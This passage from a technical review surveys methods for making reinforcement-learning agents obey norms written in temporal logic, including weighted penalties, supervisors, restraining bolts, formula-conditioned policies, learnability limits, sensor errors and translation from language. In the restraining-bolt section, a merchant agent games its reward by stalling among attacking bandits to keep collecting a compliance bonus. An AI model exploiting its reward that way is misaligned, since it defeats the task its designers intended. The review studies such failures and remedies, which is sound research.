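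In another test, there was broken glass on the floor, and a person in the next room had an 80% chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrived. The robot could vacuum up the glass and damage itself, for a penalty of 200, or it could leave the glass there forever and warn the person so they could avoid it. The penalty for the second option was 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 for the possible interruption plus 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for the permanent mess, or 103.96 in total. The robot chose to warn the person.

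This choice depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. With a factor of 0.999, the penalty for a permanent mess would be 1,000 instead of 100, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

The method also becomes impractical with more than a few norms. If each of ten norms has a three-state automaton, the number of states grows by a factor of up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for every ordinary action.

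### Learning the weights, and whether they transfer

People set the vacuum robot's weights by hand. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead infer weights from behaviour, using a method described in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018). The planner can compute the best policy for any set of weights, so the method adjusts the weights to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that policy and the demonstrator's.

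Many weights may fit the behaviour equally well. As with rewards, only their relative sizes matter, and behaviour often constrains these only loosely. Suppose the cleaning norm has a weight of 1, and a demonstrator waits for a three-step puddle to dry. This shows only that the weight on damage is above 2.97. In a second building, puddles take ten steps to dry, so waiting is preferable only if the weight on damage is above 9.56.

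| Weight on damage | Three-step puddle | Ten-step puddle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wait | Vacuum and get damaged |
| 8 | Wait | Vacuum and get damaged |
| 200 | Wait | Wait |

All three weights explain the first building perfectly, but two of them fail in the second if the demonstrator's true weight was 200. The inferred penalty for wet cells failed in the same way when the dry route became longer. Norm weights therefore reintroduce the reward function's transfer problem, because the weighted violation cost is itself a reward function on the product MDP.

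But the problem is smaller than before. If the robot can be certain of obeying every norm in the new building, any positive weights lead it to do so. The exact weights matter only when norms conflict or when the robot can't rule out a violation. An ordinary learned reward can fail even when nothing conflicts, as the two-doors example shows. A person also has far fewer numbers to check. Someone who finds that damage counts only as much as three steps of dirt can see that this is too little and raise the weight.

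Better demonstrations would narrow the range of weights. If puddles always cause damage, demonstrations cannot distinguish between weights above 100, because even a permanently dirty room carries a penalty of only 100. A puddle with a 1% chance of causing damage can distinguish between some of these weights. Vacuuming at once has an expected penalty of 2 if the weight is 200, so the demonstrator vacuums, but 400 if the weight is 40,000, so the demonstrator waits.

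Kasenberg's method for learning weights needs the formulas in advance, and he left learning the formulas and weights together to future work. He also wrote that complex reasoning about duties would require a logic with deontic operators.

### Supervisors that check every action

When people already know the norms, they can impose them on a learner directly. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues developed a normative supervisor for this. Before each action, a theorem prover uses the norms and the current state to work out which actions comply, and the agent chooses among those. If no action complies, the supervisor offers the least bad ones. It can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, because the duty to announce takes effect as soon as the robot is inside.

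People can change a supervisor's norms without retraining the agent, whereas an agent that learned the norms during training must be retrained. But a supervisor adds computation at every step and does not look ahead. If a corridor's only way out is through a staff room the robot may not enter, the supervisor still allows each step down the corridor, because each step complies, and the robot ends up with no compliant way forward.

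*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) instead uses the supervisor during training to punish violations, which gives the agent a reason to avoid such corridors. *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning* (Schmitt, 2025) combines trial-and-error learning with a logic-based planner and tests the combination on conflicting and contrary-to-duty norms in a grid world with moving obstacles.

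### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt, named after the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient, changes the agent's rewards. In the original version, the agent earns a bonus whenever its run so far satisfies a formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed why this can backfire with conditional norms.

In their example, a merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. The norm G (atTree → ¬extract) forbids taking wood. The merchant satisfies it whenever it is not at a tree, so it earns the bonus r for almost anything it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to exceed 103.1 before obeying the norm brings more reward than taking the wood. But if r is above 60.0, the merchant gets even more reward by staying where bandits are attacking it and collecting the bonus for as long as it can,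 so no value of r makes it both obey the norm and finish its journey.

Their solution, the normative restraining bolt, punishes each violation but doesn't reward compliance, so the merchant gains nothing by stalling. People still had to find the right penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed (AIhub, *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, 2025).

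*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) addressed both problems. People rank the norms, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The agent learns the long-run value of its actions separately for each norm, so people can suspend a norm or bring it back without retraining.

In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed at least one dangerous area. The merchant crossed one and avoided another, even though the route through the second had more to collect.

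The penalties were 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already has a reason to reach the market, where it sells its goods, while the dangerous route offers more resources. The penalties therefore depend more on what the merchant can gain on one map than on the importance of the norms. If another map had more ore among the bandits, a penalty of 57.5 might be too small to keep the merchant away. The ranking of the norms would still apply, but someone would have to recompute the penalties. Computing them for these two norms on a small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

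Two further tests covered contrary-to-duty obligations and permissions. In the first, a merchant that entered a dangerous area and was attacked had to give up its goods. The researchers forced the merchant through one such area, where it gave up its goods, and it then avoided the next. In the second, taking wood was banned, but after 15 steps a merchant with no wood was allowed to take some. This exception was a reward of 88.1 that cancelled the equal penalty for breaking the ban. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the exception applied, and obeyed the ban from then on.

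### When strict priorities go wrong

A strict ranking of norms can stop an agent from acting at all. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage. They therefore score policies in a way that allows slightly more violations of a high-ranking norm in exchange for far fewer violations of a lower one. They then train agents with many different penalties to find those that give a high score.

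They tested this in the video game Pac-Man, using neural networks instead of tables of values. The hardest set of norms required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, forbade eating ghosts, and required it to stop for one turn after eating one. The best Pac-Man could do was eat exactly one ghost and then stop. Agents trained with the better of the two learning algorithms came close to this. They missed the deadline in about 3% of games, ate 1.1 ghosts per game and almost always stopped after eating one. Agents trained without norms ate about 3.6 ghosts per game.

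The other algorithm handled conflict poorly. With only the first two norms, its agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and won 18%, compared with 84% without norms.

The search took a lot of computation because it ran 100 trials for each set of norms and trained five agents in each trial. The longest training runs lasted about five hours on one processor core, so a single set of norms could require up to roughly 2,500 core-hours.

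On the merchant's map, Neufeld and colleagues' search found different penalties than the 2025 algorithm did, but the merchant behaved the same way. As with the puddles, two sets of penalties that produce the same behaviour on one map may produce different behaviour on another.

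## Acting on a formula in a new environment

Unlike the merchant's penalties, a formula needs no adjustment for a new map. But a robot with the right formula still has to find a plan for each new building, learn what its actions do there, and use its sensors to tell which of the formula's propositions are true.

### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues showed that a penalty tuned for one chance of slipping can fail for another, and that practice may never reveal whether an action satisfies G good. Their remedy is geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. With a chance of 10%, "always good" means that the agent must stay in the good state until the operator expires, which takes ten steps on average. Let e be the chance of expiry and ε the chance of leaving the good state. The probability of success V then satisfies

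V = e + (1 − e)(1 − ε)V, so V = e / (e + ε − eε).

With e = 0.1, V is 1 if the agent never leaves and 0.9991 if ε is 0.01%. Plain LTL would give 1 and 0. An agent that can't tell these cases apart therefore loses less than 0.001 in V.

For "eventually" and "until", expiry counts as failure. To plan, Littman and colleagues turn the formula into a small MDP with random expiry, combine it with the environment's MDP, and give a reward of 1 for success. They tested this on two 25-cell grids with the same task, which was to avoid blue until reaching red and then go to green. In the second grid, blue cells formed a partial wall between red and green. The agent walked around the wall to reach red, then went straight through it to green because the ban on blue had ended. The planner had a model of each grid and solved each one from scratch.

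A suitable expiry rate depends on distances, so Littman and colleagues go too far in calling such specifications environment-independent. Suppose a direct route takes 5 steps and has a 20% chance of hitting a bad state, while a safe route takes 6. With a 10% expiry rate per step, the safe route succeeds with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and the direct one with 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.47, so the agent takes the safe route. In a larger building where the safe route takes 8 steps and the direct one still takes 5, the safe route's probability of success falls to 0.43 and the agent takes the direct route. An expiry rate of 1% would prevent this, but someone has to choose it with the larger building in mind.

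### Policies that take a formula as input

Planning from scratch in each building requires a model of that building. Many researchers instead train one neural network on many tasks, so that it can follow a new formula without further training. The network's input must include what remains to be done, which the original formula doesn't show.

One solution is to rewrite the formula after every step, a procedure called progression. Pannacci and colleagues use it with the following rule for "until", where prog(φ) is what remains of φ after the current step:

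prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

In other words, either ψ's requirements start now, or φ holds now and the whole formula still applies. Suppose a robot must stay off wet cells until it picks up a parcel, and then eventually reach a desk:

| What the robot detects | What remains of ¬wet U (parcel ∧ F desk) |
|---|---|
| A dry cell with no parcel | The same formula |
| A dry cell with the parcel | F desk |
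| A wet cell with no parcel | "False": the robot has failed |

LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, represents the part of the formula still to be satisfied as a tree of operators and propositions. A graph neural network then turns the tree into an input for the policy. The method can't handle tasks with no end point, such as returning to a charger again and again.

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, use the formula's automaton instead. Their program works in four steps:

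1. It lists the paths through the automaton that satisfy the formula.
2. It turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid on the way.
3. The network, which has practised on random sequences of this kind, estimates how well it could carry out each one from where it is.
4. The agent follows the most promising sequence until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

For example, an agent told to reach green or yellow without ever touching blue can choose between two sequences. If a blue zone lies in front of the green one, the agent should estimate a higher value for yellow and go there.

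### Success on unseen formulas

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 complex formulas that it had not seen in training. The settings were a grid of letters, a simulated robot driving among coloured zones, and a simpler flat world in which zones could overlap. DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86% to 100%, compared with 7% to 100% for LTL2Action.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) found in *One Subgoal at a Time* that longer formulas were harder for both LTL2Action and DeepLTL. On eight longer formulas, LTL2Action's average success rate was 24% in the letter grid and 12% in the zone environment, while DeepLTL's was 76% and 87%. Their own method, GenZ-LTL, averaged 95% and 98%. It gives the network only the current subgoal, so the network's input is no more unfamiliar for a long formula than for a short one. It also treats the things to avoid as hard constraints.

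GenZ-LTL also simplifies the network's input. If the subgoal is to reach green while avoiding blue and yellow, the program leaves out the colours and gives the network one set of distances to "the zone to reach" and another to "the nearest zone to avoid".

For norms, the most informative test is Guo and colleagues' run of 10,000 steps among the zones, ten times the training length. The robot had to keep visiting blue and green zones and never touch yellow or magenta ones. It broke the prohibition in 7% of runs with GenZ-LTL and 39% with DeepLTL. If the risk was constant, DeepLTL's rate is about one violation in 20,000 steps, so only about 5% of 1,000-step runs would include one. A policy that looks safe in short tests may therefore be unreliable at following an "always" rule.

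Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, reimplemented six methods and compared them under the same conditions, training each ten times. Two were new. SemLTL, from *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026), provides the policy with automaton states that carry information about their meaning. StructLTL, from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), represents a task as a sequence of logical conditions, so a network that can achieve a and b separately can attempt "a and b". GCRL-LTL, an older method, searches the automaton for a series of subgoals and pursues them one at a time.

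These are the average success rates on tasks that end in finite time:

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | – |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified view | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full view | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |

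Much of GenZ-LTL's success with the robot arm comes from the simplified view. People have to design this view for each kind of sensor, and it doesn't work in the warehouse.

Taking one subgoal at a time also makes an agent short-sighted. In one test, the agent had to start by choosing between two one-way conveyor belts. Both led past all the early subgoals, but only one led to the last. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, no better than always choosing the same belt, while methods that took the whole task into account generally did well even with 32 subgoals. The normative supervisor that let a robot walk down a corridor with no permitted exit had the same weakness.

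An agent that uses the whole task can still fail to plan ahead. In another test, entering a purple zone removed every green zone, so an agent that would need a green zone later had to avoid purple ones. StructLTL succeeded 92.7% of the time and DeepLTL 83.6%, but SemLTL succeeded 67.5% of the time, slightly less often than GenZ-LTL at 70.0%.

A larger vocabulary also hurt performance. When Jackermeier and colleagues trained the robot arm with more propositions but tested it on the same tasks, every method except GenZ-LTL with the simplified view got worse. Of the others, StructLTL did best with up to nine propositions but declined sharply beyond that. Real robots may need far more than nine. For example, dividing each of three coordinates into ten intervals gives 1,000 possible positions. Cloete and colleagues use propositions with adjustable parameters to avoid listing every position.

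### An old norm in a new building

Most of these results are for new formulas in a familiar kind of environment. The letters and zones move to random positions in every episode, so the agents can handle new layouts, but they trained on layouts generated the same way, with the same robot, sensors and zone sizes. A robot that takes a norm to another building already knows the formula, but the environment may differ in ways its training never covered.

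Guo and colleagues partly tested this by changing the size of the zones and the number of zones of each colour, while using short formulas of a familiar type. Every method did worse with larger or more numerous zones, because there was less free space to move through. GenZ-LTL still had the highest success rate and the fewest violations.

They also tested an environment that rules out one way of satisfying a formula. The robot had to avoid yellow until it reached either a magenta zone or a place that was both blue and green. The blue and green zones were nearer, but they didn't overlap. Agents using the other methods tended to get stuck trying to reach both colours at once. GenZ-LTL drops a subgoal after a time limit, so its agent could go to magenta instead.

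Another benchmark, *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026), lets researchers vary the environment more widely. Its 19 versions include wheeled and four-legged robots, moving zones, and cameras in place of distance sensors. Guo and colleagues note that earlier studies often used a single environment or a narrow range of them.

A network can handle new maps more easily if it receives the map as an input. Ye, Hou and colleagues (2026) built such a planner in *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection*. It produces routes for new obstacle layouts without retraining, but the map does not show other changes, such as a newly polished floor.

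In all this work, people or programs wrote the formulas. High success rates therefore show that an agent can often carry out a correct formula, but they don't measure whether a learner would have inferred it. Errors in learning the formula also compound with errors in carrying it out. If a learner finds the right formula 80% of the time and the agent then satisfies it 90% of the time, the agent has the right formula and satisfies it in only 72% of cases.

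### What practice cannot settle

When the dynamics are new and unknown, the agent has to learn them by trial and error. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) worked out which formulas can be guaranteed to be learnable this way. Their standard was "probably approximately correct" learning. For any ε and δ above zero, the algorithm must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

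They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard in every environment only if the formula has a fixed horizon, meaning a number of steps after which every run has definitely satisfied or violated it. "Dry now and at the next step" has a horizon, but G ¬wet and F atDesk do not. Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version at about the same time.

An example with two sticky doors shows the reason. A robot in a hall must push one of the doors at every step, and each push has a small probability p of opening the door and sending the robot through permanently. One door leads to a dry room and the other to a wet one, but the robot doesn't know which is which. The norm is G ¬wet. The robot can only guess which door to push until one of them opens during practice, and then it knows.

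If p is one in a million, there is a 90% chance that neither door opens in 100,000 practice pushes. A robot that then guesses wrong and keeps pushing will eventually enter the wet room with certainty, so its chance of obeying the norm is 0 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues show that the number of trials N must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 trials if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, there is no way to tell whether the robot has run enough trials. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a problem like this, the number of trials needed rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

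One solution is to give the norm a finite horizon. If the robot only has to stay dry for 100 steps, pushing the wrong door leads to a violation at most 0.01% of the time, so a wrong guess hardly matters. Discounting and GLTL's expiring operators have a similar effect because they give little weight to the distant future. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result to a broad class of objectives, roughly those whose value a program can estimate to any required accuracy from a long enough part of a run.

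These guarantees come from giving less weight to rare accidents, not from learning more about them. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, a robot that takes ten steps a second will have one about every 28 hours. A reward learner with a discounted penalty gets its guarantee the same way, and it would also be guessing in the hall with two doors. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for preferring rewards to formulas.

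Knowledge about the building is a better remedy when it is available. If someone can guarantee that p is at least 0.001, about 4,600 pushes give a 99% chance of seeing a door open.

### When the detector is wrong

All six methods in Jaxolotl's comparison received accurate labels from the simulator. Real detectors make mistakes, and under an "always" rule these add up, as they did on the dry route of 40 cells. A detector that errs independently on 1% of steps judges 100 steps in a row correctly only about 37% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 2,000.

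Taking three independent readings at each step and following the majority would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.03% and raise the 37% to 97%. But if a camera misreads a shiny tile once, it will probably misread it again, so extra readings add little in that case.

Detection errors affect "eventually" rules differently. If a robot must eventually reach a desk, a false detection makes it stop before it arrives, but after a missed detection it can often stay at the desk and look again.

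Pannacci and colleagues train the detector without labels. Their program runs the detector's outputs through a soft version of the formula's automaton to predict the reward for the run, and adjusts the detector when the prediction is wrong. A single task might not be enough to tell two symbols apart. If the task is "reach the egg or the pickaxe", for example, a detector that swaps the two still predicts the right reward. Training on many tasks makes such mistakes easier to expose.

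In a world of coloured zones, the detector was more than 95% accurate, and most of the difficulty was in judging whether the robot was close enough to a zone to count as inside it. The agent scored 1 for success, −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. When the task was to visit zones in certain orders, it averaged 0.93 on unseen formulas with more sequences, compared with 0.98 for an agent given the true labels. When the agent also had to avoid one colour throughout, the scores were close to zero or negative, but they were also poor with the true labels, so the main problem there was the policy.

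The detector still needs someone to judge whether practice runs satisfied the formula, and it would need new judgments in a building where wet floors look different.

Wrong labels also make it harder to learn the rule itself. Suppose a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee to the office, but its detector sometimes misses the coffee. One run with coffee and one without can produce the same labels but different rewards, and no reward machine that reads only those labels can fit both. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example of this kind.

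*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a method that uses inductive logic programming to find a reward machine that covers as many histories with fairly certain labels as possible. The machine doesn't have to fit them all, so this method, like the probabilistic specification learners, can keep a good rule despite some bad data. In tests with several levels of noise, agents with the learned machines did about as well as agents with handwritten ones, and better than agents that used recurrent neural networks as memory.

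Some perception problems come from missing sensors rather than errors. Guo and colleagues point out that a robot with only a blue sensor can't learn to reach green zones if the zones are in random places. More generally, *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) establishes conditions under which a robot's sensor-based propositions are sufficient to express a task. A robot that can detect only colours doesn't meet such conditions for a norm about ownership, however well it has learned the formula.

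### From sentences to formulas

People in a new building will usually state their norms in ordinary language. Language models can translate many such sentences into LTL, but their mistakes can change what a norm requires. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested several models given only a few examples. The models often succeeded when a sentence had a clear trigger, response and time span, and all scored perfectly on one requirement that the researchers had rated hard.

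On another requirement, the models often reversed the "if … then". The same mistake would turn the office manager's rule "be on a wet cell only in an emergency", G (wet → emergency), into G (emergency → wet). The robot could then walk through puddles at any time, and would have to stand in one during every emergency. A person who reads LTL can spot this at once, but a test on a dry day without emergencies would not reveal it.

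The models also left out parts of requirements. One requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could only listen. The translations often covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both.

The program in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) builds the formula by answering a series of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, rather than by generating free text. On three benchmarks, it was at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally, and it used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. It also worked with propositions and temporal patterns that were not in its training data.

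When a new building comes with new words, that flexibility helps only with translating them. If a visitor says "keep off the slippery parts", the program can put "slippery" into a well-formed formula, but the robot still needs a detector for slippery floors.
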